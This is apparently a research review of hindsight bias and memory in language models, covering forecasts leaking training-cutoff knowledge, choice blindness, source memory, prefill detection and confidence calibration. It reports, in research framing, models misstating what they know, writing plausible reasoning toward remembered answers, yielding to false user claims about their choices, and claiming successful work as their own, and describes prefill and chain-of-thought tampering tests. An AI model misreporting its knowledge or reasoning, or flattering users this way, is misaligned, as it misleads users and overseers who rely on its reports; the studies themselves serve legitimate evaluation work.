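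A more direct approach is to train the bias away. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that train a model to repeat the answer it gives when the biasing detail is missing. This builds the blind copy's answer into the weights, so nobody has to call the copy later, but it works only if a clean version of the prompt exists and the model answers it well. Demir and colleagues instead reward the model for responding equally well to prompts that differ only in race or gender, except where the difference matters. A blind copy can't make that exception, so it will give worse advice when, for example, a patient's sex affects the right dose of a drug.

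### From decisions to facts

Christian and Mazor tested decisions, but self-calling would work just as well for a question such as "Would you have known that an alligator has 76 teeth?" This prompt is easier to edit than a scholarship application, because only one number has to be removed. But editing the prompt can't remove a number that the model learned in training.

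## Answers learned in training: telling a model to forget

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in late 2026 whether it would have expected, in January 2023, that Joe Biden would drop out of the 2024 presidential race. The chatbot and every fresh copy of it learned the outcome in training, so the baseline used in the earlier tests doesn't exist.

A researcher can still tell the model to act as if its knowledge ended on an earlier date. Li and colleagues call the resulting behaviour *simulated ignorance*, in contrast to *true ignorance*, which is how a model behaves when it has never encountered the answer. If the instruction works, the two should look alike. Much of this research comes from finance and forecasting, where people want to test a model's predictions on past events instead of waiting for new ones.

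### Forecasts that are too good

A common measure of a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability *p* that someone gave an event and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and a lower average is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

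Li and colleagues told the nine models in their Metaculus test to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, when none of the 477 questions had been resolved. If the instruction had fully worked, the models should have done about as well on the older questions, whose answers they could have learned in training, as on the newer ones. They still did better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap. It closed 91 percent on business questions but 33 percent on geopolitical ones, perhaps because models learn heavily reported events such as elections more thoroughly.

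Two checks count against the possibility that the newer questions were harder. In one, two models answered the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204.

The other check used human forecasters on Metaculus, whose early predictions scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. Li and colleagues compare this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, which seems to come from the runs without the cutoff instruction. The average differences they report with the instruction are smaller, between 0.064 and 0.097, but even the smallest is about six times the human difference.

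When the models had to reason before answering, more than 98 percent of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated a base rate of 10 to 20 percent from past wars and then answered 4 percent, which was close to the truth. A careful forecaster might have given the same answer in 2022, so no single answer proves that a model used its knowledge of the outcome, and the evidence comes from the average over hundreds of questions.

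Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others: 0.086 against 0.064 when they answered directly, and 0.097 against 0.067 when asked to reason first. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards these models both for following instructions and for correct answers, so they learn to write acceptable reasoning that leads to the answer they remember. A simpler possibility is that they remember more. The gap isn't adjusted for how much each model had to forget, and there were only three reasoning models.

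### Why a good forecast and a memory look the same

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it about US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They counted an answer as accurate if it was on the correct side of 2.5 percent, a rate that growth exceeded in about half of the quarters. The result depended on whether the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message.

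| Where the instruction appeared | Accuracy, 1990–2010 | Accuracy, 2011–2023 | Answers and refusals, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50 answers, 1 refusal |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 18 answers, 32 refusals |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 13 answers, 38 refusals |

When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, GPT-4o was as accurate about the years it was supposed to ignore as about the earlier ones. Its accuracy after its real training cutoff was 40 percent, though this figure covers only a few quarters. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model usually declined to answer, and about two thirds of the answers it did give were correct.

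Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy can't be read as partial success. A researcher wants to know what GPT-4o would have forecast if its training had stopped in 2010, but the only model available was trained on data up to 2023. Suppose this model correctly forecasts growth above 2.5 percent for some quarter. It may have inferred the answer from older information, or it may have recalled it. If the forecast is wrong, the model may have made a real forecasting error, or it may have recalled the right answer and be imitating a less informed forecaster. Because every output is compatible with either forecast from the missing 2010 model, the output can't show which one that model would have made. Statisticians describe such a forecast as *not identified*.

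The same argument applies to models given further training to make them forget. Unless someone can show what changed inside the model, we can't tell whether it lost the information or only learned not to reveal it.

The argument is sound for individual forecasts, but it doesn't rule out estimating the average leak. Li and colleagues did this by assuming that the two sets of questions were about equally hard, then checking that assumption. No such assumption can show what a model would have said about one particular quarter. A user who asks "Would you have seen this coming?" is asking about such a single case, and if the model learned the outcome in training, nobody can check its reply against a rerun.

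### Forgetting the pandemic but not the delay

Forgetting an event also means forgetting its consequences. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked to say, as of 2018, when the Tokyo Olympics will take place. The right answer is 2020, the date planned at the time. A model that says 2021 has used its knowledge of the pandemic, although the question doesn't mention it.

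The study tested three models on questions of this kind, on plain facts such as who is president, and on words with newer meanings, such as "TikTok". Telling the models to forget worked for about 82.5 percent of the plain facts and 70 percent of the words, but only 19.2 percent of the indirect consequences.

The last figure is probably too low. The study counted a success only when the instruction changed a model's answer, so a model that said 2020 without the instruction could not succeed. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reused the questions but kept only those that all its models answered correctly without a cutoff. On these questions, the same instruction changed GPT-4o's answer 57 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent in the original study.

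Asai and colleagues also found that small additions to the prompt changed the results a great deal. Under a stricter measure, which required the correct answer as of the cutoff, GPT-4o succeeded on 50.5 percent of these questions. Telling it to think step by step lowered its success rate to 25.1 percent, possibly because it brought up later events while reasoning. Having it first restate its cutoff in a short sentence raised the rate to 64.6 percent.

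In the original study, models trained to reason did much better than others. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71 percent of the indirect questions and OpenAI's o3 on about half, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o stayed near 15 percent. This looks like the opposite of what Li and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. To answer "2020", a model can work out that it has to leave out the pandemic and then undo the pandemic's effect. A forecast of 4 or 14 percent has no such obvious correction, and a model may not be able to tell how much its knowledge contributed.

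In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) explicitly connect this problem with hindsight bias. They tested forecasts of share prices and the dates of past events, first checking that the model knew the answers, since it can't leak what it doesn't know. For example, they then asked for Meta's share price a year after a pretended date and counted a forecast within 3 percent of the real price as a leak. When the prompt gave only the pretended date, 87 percent of GPT-4o's forecasts were leaks. Explicitly telling the model to use no information from after that date cut this to 7 percent.

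However, GPT-4o's forecasts became less realistic, and their average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from 72 dollars to 491. A model can avoid the true price by feigning ignorance and giving an absurd one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed closer to the analysts, at an average distance of 84 dollars, but still leaked 44 percent of the time.

Models had more trouble suppressing the dates of unexpected events, such as disasters, when the pretended date was close to the event. Even with the explicit instruction, GPT-4o gave the exact date in 38 percent of cases when pretending it was a week before the event, and in 3.5 percent when pretending it was a year before. Some questions revealed that the event had happened, so a model had to ignore part of the prompt as well as its own knowledge.

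These failures may occur partly because models don't reliably store when information became available. Crane, Karra and Soto (*Total Recall?*, 2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past US growth figures, which statisticians publish and later revise. Its answers blended the first figure with the revised ones, whichever version the prompt requested. A model that has merged these figures can't recover the first one, even if it follows the instruction as well as it can. This merging resembles Fischhoff's proposal that people absorb an outcome into everything else they know. The resemblance is weaker when the outcome appears only in the prompt.

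### Asking the model what it knows

A tester might try to avoid the problem by asking the model which outcomes it already knows and dropping those questions. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. In one version, the model chose among four values. In another, each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model didn't know it and was guessing. To make lucky guesses rarer, they measured accuracy mainly on facts that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Chance accuracy was about 27 percent.

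GPT-5 chose the right value for 76 percent of these facts but claimed to know only 38 percent of all the facts. Its claims were informative, since it was right 95 percent of the time when it said it knew the answer and 61 percent of the time when it said it didn't. But because that second figure is so high, dropping the questions it claimed to know would still leave many whose answers it had learned.

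Some of these denials may be accurate. GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct value, 55.51. It may have recognised the number among four options without being able to produce it. The gap between accuracy (59 percent) and claimed knowledge (5 percent) was widest for share prices.

Telling GPT-5 to pretend it was an earlier date further widened the gap between what it said it knew and what its answers showed it knew. When Qian and colleagues asked it to predict the values without a pretended date, it claimed to know the outcome 39 percent of the time. When they told it to answer as of the end of the month before, it claimed this only 1 percent of the time, but its accuracy barely fell, from 76 to 75 percent.

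Llama 3.3 70B erred in the other direction. Its accuracy fell to chance for values after mid-2021, but it claimed to know values up to early 2023. Someone who relied on its claims would throw away almost two years of usable questions.

### Measuring what a model has stored

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* measures how much probability a model puts on "up" or "down" instead of "unknown" when asked about a company's share price on a given date. This query doesn't depend on claims about knowledge in general. On July 29, 2020, Kodak's shares more than tripled after news of a government loan. Given only the company's name, its ticker symbol and that date, Llama 3.3 70B put 99.99 percent on "up". For dates in 2024, after its training cutoff, it always put less than 0.01 percent on "up" and "down" combined.

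Stored knowledge does no harm to a forecast unless the model uses it, so the study then tested whether recall affects forecasts made from news headlines. It fitted an equation of this form:

return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × recall + β₃ × (forecast × recall) + error

A positive β₃ means that the model's forecasts predict returns better for the companies and dates it remembers. The estimate from 91,357 headlines between 2012 and 2023 was positive. Next-day returns were about 0.21 percentage points higher when the forecast was favourable, and this difference grew by 0.067 points for each standard deviation increase in recall.

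Heavily reported days could be easier to predict for reasons other than recall, which would also produce a positive β₃. The study points out that the effect disappears in 2024, when the model had nothing to remember. This is weak evidence that recall caused the effect, because recall was near zero for every company that year, leaving hardly any variation from which to estimate it.

A model may answer the query confidently from a false memory. Llama 3.3 70B kept committing to answers about share prices for dates up to its December 2023 cutoff, long after the point where its accuracy on the facts tested by Qian and colleagues had fallen to chance. A reply of "unknown" isn't conclusive either, because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, another wording may bring out what the first one didn't. A recall test therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored.

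*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) is a test that needs no token probabilities and costs 19 to 30 dollars to run on a mid-priced commercial model. Jia gave fifteen models monthly economic data going back to 2005, and the models proposed market forecasts, each with a direction. Jia changed only what the prompt revealed about the date and measured how much more pessimistic the forecasts were in crisis months than in calm ones.

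Without the date, the models had to rely on the data. Adding it widened the gap in pessimism between crisis and calm months by 23.7 percentage points in one small Qwen3.6 model's forecasts. When Jia attached false dates to the data, forecasts tended to be more pessimistic if the false date fell in a crisis month. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the forecasts by their false dates than by their true ones. All six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025 reacted to the date, but none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect did.

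One of those older models, Llama 3.1 70B, showed signs of recalling market outcomes up to its stated cutoff, but the date didn't change its forecasts. A model can therefore remember an outcome without using it. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) found something similar in a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. When shown undated economic data from 147 months, the model named the exact month 81 percent of the time, so removing the dates had not hidden the period. Forecasts that drew on the model's memory should have repeated the errors in it, but the study's forecasts of consumer confidence, which used the same model, did not.

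Another test changes only the forecast date and doesn't require knowing the true outcome. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models economic figures, told them to use no other knowledge from after an early cutoff, and asked for an interest rate forecast. They then repeated the request with the same figures and cutoff but a forecast date far in the future. A model that obeyed the cutoff should give similar forecasts both times, but none of the tested models did. Some of the difference could be reasonable, since a forecaster may trust old knowledge less when much more time has passed.

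### Models whose training stops at a date

To test models on answers they don't know, *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, excludes any question that opened before a model's training cutoff. But fewer questions qualify with each new model. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended only two weeks before its test period began on March 1, 2026. Jia also found that the latest market outcomes models could recall were up to eight months older than the cutoff dates their developers gave.

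The alternative is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Such a *date-limited model* doesn't need to be told to ignore later events, as long as no later text got into its training data. Researchers have built series of these models, one for each of several years, so that they can ask a 2014 model about 2015.

So far, date-limited models are much less capable than ordinary ones. Qian and colleagues tested three families of them, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Many of the models couldn't handle the multiple-choice format and kept picking the first option, so the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to each value. Accuracy was between 25 and 30 percent both before and after the models' cutoffs, about the same as guessing, so the models didn't know even the earlier facts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* mentions a larger date-limited model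 with 4 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model it tested.

Small date-limited models could still help test simulated ignorance directly. A researcher could train two models in the same way, one on text up to 2018 and the other on text up to 2022, and tell the second to answer as if it were 2018. Comparing their answers question by question would show how well the second model reproduces the answers of an earlier version of itself, and the researcher would not have to assume which questions are harder. The questions would have to be about facts prominent enough for small models to learn.

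For a large commercial model, the same comparison would require retraining it from scratch on older text. A small model from 2010 can't substitute for the retrained model, because its answers show only what a small model would have said.

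## Remembering an earlier answer: swapped choices and source memory

When a model has already answered the question earlier in the conversation, a tester can check its later claims about that answer against the record, without a retrained model or a fresh copy. But it remains unclear how the model arrives at those claims. It might read its earlier answer, infer what it probably said, or accept the user's account of what it said.

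### Choice blindness in people

Psychologists have studied the last possibility in people by misleading them about their own choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent) immediately, and at most 26 percent when everything they said later is counted.

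Some participants justified the choice with a feature that only the rejected face had, while others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had originally chosen. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real ones. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*. Later studies found it in consumer choices, moral decisions and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

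People also miss swaps in text. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot replies, a kind of judgment companies use to train language models. In four of each person's twenty comparisons, the next page presented the rejected reply as their choice. Participants objected to only 9 percent of these swaps. But in another 34.5 percent, their justification described the reply they had originally chosen, so the original choice still influenced what they wrote.

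Participants may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs, swapped eight of each person's choices, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time. Once they knew about the manipulation, they correctly identified more than 80 percent of the swaps they had not reported, and they rarely mistook an unswapped choice for a swapped one. Their pupils had widened on the unreported swaps too. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

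This result shows that a person who defends a choice they never made may know they never made it. It doesn't show how many of Johansson's participants noticed the card trick, which was more convincing than a wrong picture on a screen.

### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better reply in each pair and explained why. If it chose B, Wu responded, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made A stronger. The model's own choice and reasons stayed in the conversation.

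Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 percent of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the claim 99 times out of 100. In the remaining case, it had first called reply A "unhelpful and repetitive", but after being told that it preferred A, it described the same reply as "focused, clear, and relevant".

In another condition, the models first gave only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Four models then accepted the claim significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still almost never accepted it, and one accepted it less often. Wu writes in the abstract that removing the reasoning makes blindness "surge from near-zero to over 50%". That is true of DeepSeek-R1, but eleven of the fifteen models showed no significant rise.

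Wu concludes that some models compare the claim with the wording of their earlier reasons, while others go back to the two replies. A simpler possibility is that the models that kept correcting the claim just read the letter B, which was still in the conversation. The models that accepted the claim had the same letter available, but they may have failed to use it, given more weight to the user's statement, or taken the question as a request to argue for A. Having given reasons makes the contradiction harder to miss, since a model that has just criticised A would have to praise it.

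So the experiment shows how well models use a written record, but it can't show whether they remember anything beyond it. Deleting the letter would not be enough to test this, because the model could judge the two replies again and would probably prefer the same one at the temperature of zero that Wu used.

Wu also found that models accepted the false claim more often when their original preference was "weak", meaning that it differed from the human labeller's. This is a rough measure, because a model can disagree with a person and still be confident. The log-odds of A versus B in the first answer would measure preference strength more directly.

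A third condition described the model's choice correctly, but the user said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent. A coding error invalidated this condition for the other two models. Many models that reliably corrected a false account of their choice therefore abandoned the choice when a user disagreed with it.

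Changing a preference is different from misreporting an earlier one, though. A model that now says A is better could still correctly report which reply it originally picked. Asking models this would show whether pressure also distorts what they say about their earlier choices.

### Whose word was it?

A model can correctly report that a word appeared in a conversation but fail to identify who introduced it. Psychologists call memory for where information came from *source memory*. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a human test of source memory for six open-weight models: four versions of Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama 4. These are mostly mid-sized models, much less capable than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

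For half of the word pairs, the models received both words and had to copy the second. For the other half, they received only the first word and had to come up with a second. They then reported whether they had come up with the second word or been given it.

When asked immediately whether a word was their own or supplied, the models recognised their own words every time. They made more mistakes on supplied words, often after miscopying them. If a model is given "pillow" but writes "sleep", and then says the word was its own, it is right about the word it wrote. Ranjan and colleagues therefore treat copying errors separately from poor source memory.

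In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about where the words came from. In some runs, they also received feedback on each answer. The table shows the percentage of times they identified the source correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Condition | Model's own words | Supplied words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5 | 76.3 | 57.4 |
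| Feedback | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.6 |
| Both conditions combined | 47.6 | 66.4 | 57.0 |

The models seem better at identifying supplied words, but much of this comes from a tendency to answer "supplied". Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B misidentified all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Ranjan and colleagues separated this tendency from real discrimination using a measure called *d′*. It is 0 when a model can't tell the two kinds of word apart, whichever answer it favours, and 2 corresponds to about 84 percent correct for a model that favours neither answer. Without feedback, most models scored close to 0. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.0 on the shorter lists and 1.6 on the longer ones.

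Feedback removed the difference between own and supplied words without raising average accuracy, and its effects varied between models. Gemma 3 12B began to give reversed answers, with a *d′* of about −1 on the shorter lists. Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly on those lists, to a *d′* of 2.3, but its confidence became misleading. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about a third of the time, ignoring ties. Its confidence became more informative when the supplied words were considered alone, so the misleading result came from differences in confidence between own and supplied words.

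Across all the models, stated confidence after the delay did not indicate whether an answer was correct. Within a run, confidence in correct and incorrect answers differed by an average of 0.001 points on a six-point scale.

A person's memory can fade during a delay, but the word pairs stayed in the same conversation, so a model could in principle have looked up who supplied each word. The errors suggest that models don't reliably do this once more text has built up. Ranjan and colleagues also left the software's limit on context length at its default, which could be another cause of the errors. If the longer conversations exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs may have dropped out of the context.

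### When someone alters the record

Looking up an earlier answer works only if the record is genuine, and models rely on the text to identify whose answer they are reading. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a model's tendency to stick to a visible earlier answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. An experimenter can exploit this reliance by writing a prefill into the model's turn, which is the closest equivalent of Johansson's card trick.

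Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie or blockbuster games, to test whether models recognize inserted text. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the beginning of its reply or a complete earlier turn. After the model continued, they asked it whether any of its previous text had been inserted.

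When inserted text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never wrongly identified its own text as inserted. It also often returned to its usual preference without recognising the insertion. When Wang and colleagues invented a complete earlier turn, Opus did this in 28 percent of cases. In another 4 percent, it recognised the insertion but still followed it.

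A model can detect an inserted answer without remembering what it wrote. For example, if the model usually prefers indie games, a speech for blockbusters will look out of character. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models said the text wasn't theirs, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. In coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 sometimes pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind.

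Models also have trouble recognising changes to their private reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the reasoning texts they gave to four open models and warned the models that edits were possible. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50 percent expected by chance, even when the edit deleted the second half of the reasoning. The models spotted edits to another model's reasoning about as well as edits to their own.

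In a further test, Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had been changed and asked which. On one set of exam questions, the models found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases, but they found paraphrased or missing steps in less than 10 percent. One would expect this if the models were looking for text that seemed out of place, which a careful outsider could do equally well.

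### A signal without a report

Researchers can alter a model's answer while the model is still writing it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 open models simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested each model on 10,100 combinations of question and replacement word.

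Cetoli looked for a reaction in the models' probabilities as well as in their replies. The *surprisal* of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement was higher than in an unaltered answer to the same question, by between 0.06 and 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means the tokens were typically about 1.7 times less probable.

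The models stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1 percent of replies, and no model did so in more than 1.3 percent of its own. They more often remarked that a word was out of place, in 1 to 46 percent of replies, and usually explained it as a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. After the software inserted "rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

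These explanations are false, but a typing error is a sensible guess for a model with no reason to suspect its software. A correct explanation was also hard to write because the software kept replacing "the" as the model tried to comment on the problem.

The rise in surprisal is also weaker evidence of detection than it looks. Cetoli compared the words that follow "the" with the average for a whole unaltered answer, but these words are often nouns, which may be harder to predict than the average word even in normal text. Cetoli acknowledges that continuing the unaltered text from each replacement would have been more thorough. Some of the smaller rises might disappear in that comparison.

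Even a real rise would show only that the altered text made the next words harder to predict. A model would probably show a similar rise while reading someone else's message in which "scarf" replaced "the". To check whether the rise depends on authorship, a tester could put the same garbled text in the user's message and compare the two rises. If they were equal, the model's probabilities would give no evidence that it had distinguished tampering with its own writing from odd writing in general.

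The size of the rise in surprisal doesn't predict how often models remark on the odd word, either. Surprisal rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on the word in 13 percent of its replies. Qwen2.5-14B remarked on it in 46 percent, although its surprisal rose only a third as much.

Grassi's participants also had widened pupils after swaps they didn't report, but they could identify most of the swaps when asked, so it is reasonable to say that they knew. Cetoli didn't ask the models, because they tend to say yes when asked whether they noticed something. Wang and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking the same question about unaltered conversations and counting false alarms. Combining the two methods would show whether the models with the strongest signals are also the best at identifying an alteration when asked.

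Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models are much more likely to point out a replaced turn if they are asked about it. In a separate test with conversations from public datasets, several models could tell replaced turns from original ones well above chance when asked. When the models were simply told to continue the conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned that a turn seemed foreign. A model's failure to object to a false record is therefore weak evidence that it can't recognise one.

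### The missing memory test

None of these experiments uses the full memory design, and no published study appears to have run it on a language model with the first answer deleted. The hindsight test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* doesn't require the model to recall an earlier estimate.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model remembers its earlier answer. In one condition, the model's correct first answer stays in the conversation, and in another, the neutral sentence "I have noted the question" replaces it. But in the final message, the model is told to answer the question again from its own knowledge, so the experiment measures the model's current answer.

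The missing test would be easy to build from existing methods. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives the example of asking how many muscles people use to talk, where the correct answer is 72. A model might answer 30. The tester would replace that answer with a placeholder, as *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) does, and tell the model that it answered but its reply is no longer visible. The tester would then show the model 72, a false number or no number, and ask for its first answer.

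The deletion has to cover everything that could reveal the number. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) warns that later messages can still contain information from a deleted one. In its example, a user states their location, and a later reply still reveals it after the original message is deleted. In the memory test, a comment such as "That's less than half" would reveal much about the deleted number, and so would any private reasoning the service had kept.

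Comparing the model with fresh copies can reveal such leaks. Suppose the copies' most common answer to the muscle question is 40, which appears in 30 percent of runs. A model with no trace of its first answer can't match that answer more than 30 percent of the time on average, whatever strategy it uses. A clearly higher match rate on control questions would mean that something in the conversation had given the answer away.

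The test would also separate recall (*r* in Bernstein and colleagues' processing tree) from biased reconstruction (*b*), which is hard to do in people. Deleting the model's earlier answer sets *r* to zero, so all of its estimates are reconstructions and *b* can be measured on its own. Leaving the answer visible in a short conversation should bring *r* close to 1, at least for models like the nine that almost always corrected Wu.

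Judging by the errors Ranjan and colleagues found, a long conversation that still contains the model's earlier answer would fall somewhere in between. A tester could use such a conversation to check whether *r* is lower for questions whose correct answers the model has learned. The difference was small in people. A larger difference in a model would mean that learning the correct answer interferes with finding the earlier one, even when it is still in the context.

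## Confidence stated before and after an answer

Even a model that can still read its earlier answer may misreport how confident it was.

Someone who is asked for the capital of Australia may be sure they know it before "Canberra" comes to mind. Psychologists call this prediction a *feeling of knowing*. The person's confidence that "Canberra" is right, once they have said it, is called *retrospective confidence*. To answer the question "Would you have known that an alligator has 76 teeth?", a model has to report a feeling of knowing after it has already seen the answer.

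### How to score confidence

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets seven right.

| | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 98% | 92% | 0.26 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly *calibrated*, because its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Model B is badly calibrated, yet its three mistakes are the answers it gave the lowest confidence.

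The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. A researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

All of model B's answers fall into the group with confidence between 90 and 100 percent. Their average confidence is 96.2 percent and their accuracy is 70 percent, so the error is 0.262.

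*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Hindsight bias can change a model's calibration without changing its AUROC. If seeing the answers made a model add 10 points to every estimate, its AUROC would stay the same, but its calibration would get worse if the model was already overconfident and might improve if it was underconfident. A tester therefore needs to measure the hindsight shift as well as these two scores.

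### From 2022 to the present

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied both kinds of confidence. For retrospective confidence, they showed a model a proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to the reply "True". For the feeling of knowing, they trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. Large models did well at both, although the trained predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. The predictions also rose, as they should, when the context included source material that made a correct answer more likely.

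Later research found that the training that turns a language model into a chatbot harms its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after this training on multiple-choice exam questions. Before the training, the calibration error of the models' answer probabilities was between 0.04 and 0.10. The training raised it by an average of 0.13, and putting the questions in chat format added another 0.03.

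The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also seen in people.

### Confidence before and after solving a problem

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, told seven models to estimate their chance of solving a problem without solving it yet. Each model then answered the problem and, after that, estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The problems covered factual recall, logic and mathematics. The last three rows of the table give averages for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

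| Model | Domain | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 → 0.27 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
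| Open models | Facts | 0.33 → 0.27 | 0.61 → 0.66 |
| Open models | Logic | 0.38 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.59 |
| Open models | Mathematics | 0.33 → 0.28 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

Confidence stated after the answer usually separated right from wrong answers better than confidence stated before it, but often only slightly. The largest gain was Sonnet's in mathematics, where its confidence did not separate them beforehand but did so fairly well afterwards. In logic, however, Sonnet's confidence separated them better beforehand.

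The calibration errors are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because Kale selected the problems so that at most 65 percent of the answers were right. If a model normally solves 95 percent of such problems and states 95 percent confidence, it will look far too confident on a selection where it gets at most 65 percent right. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on the share of right answers.

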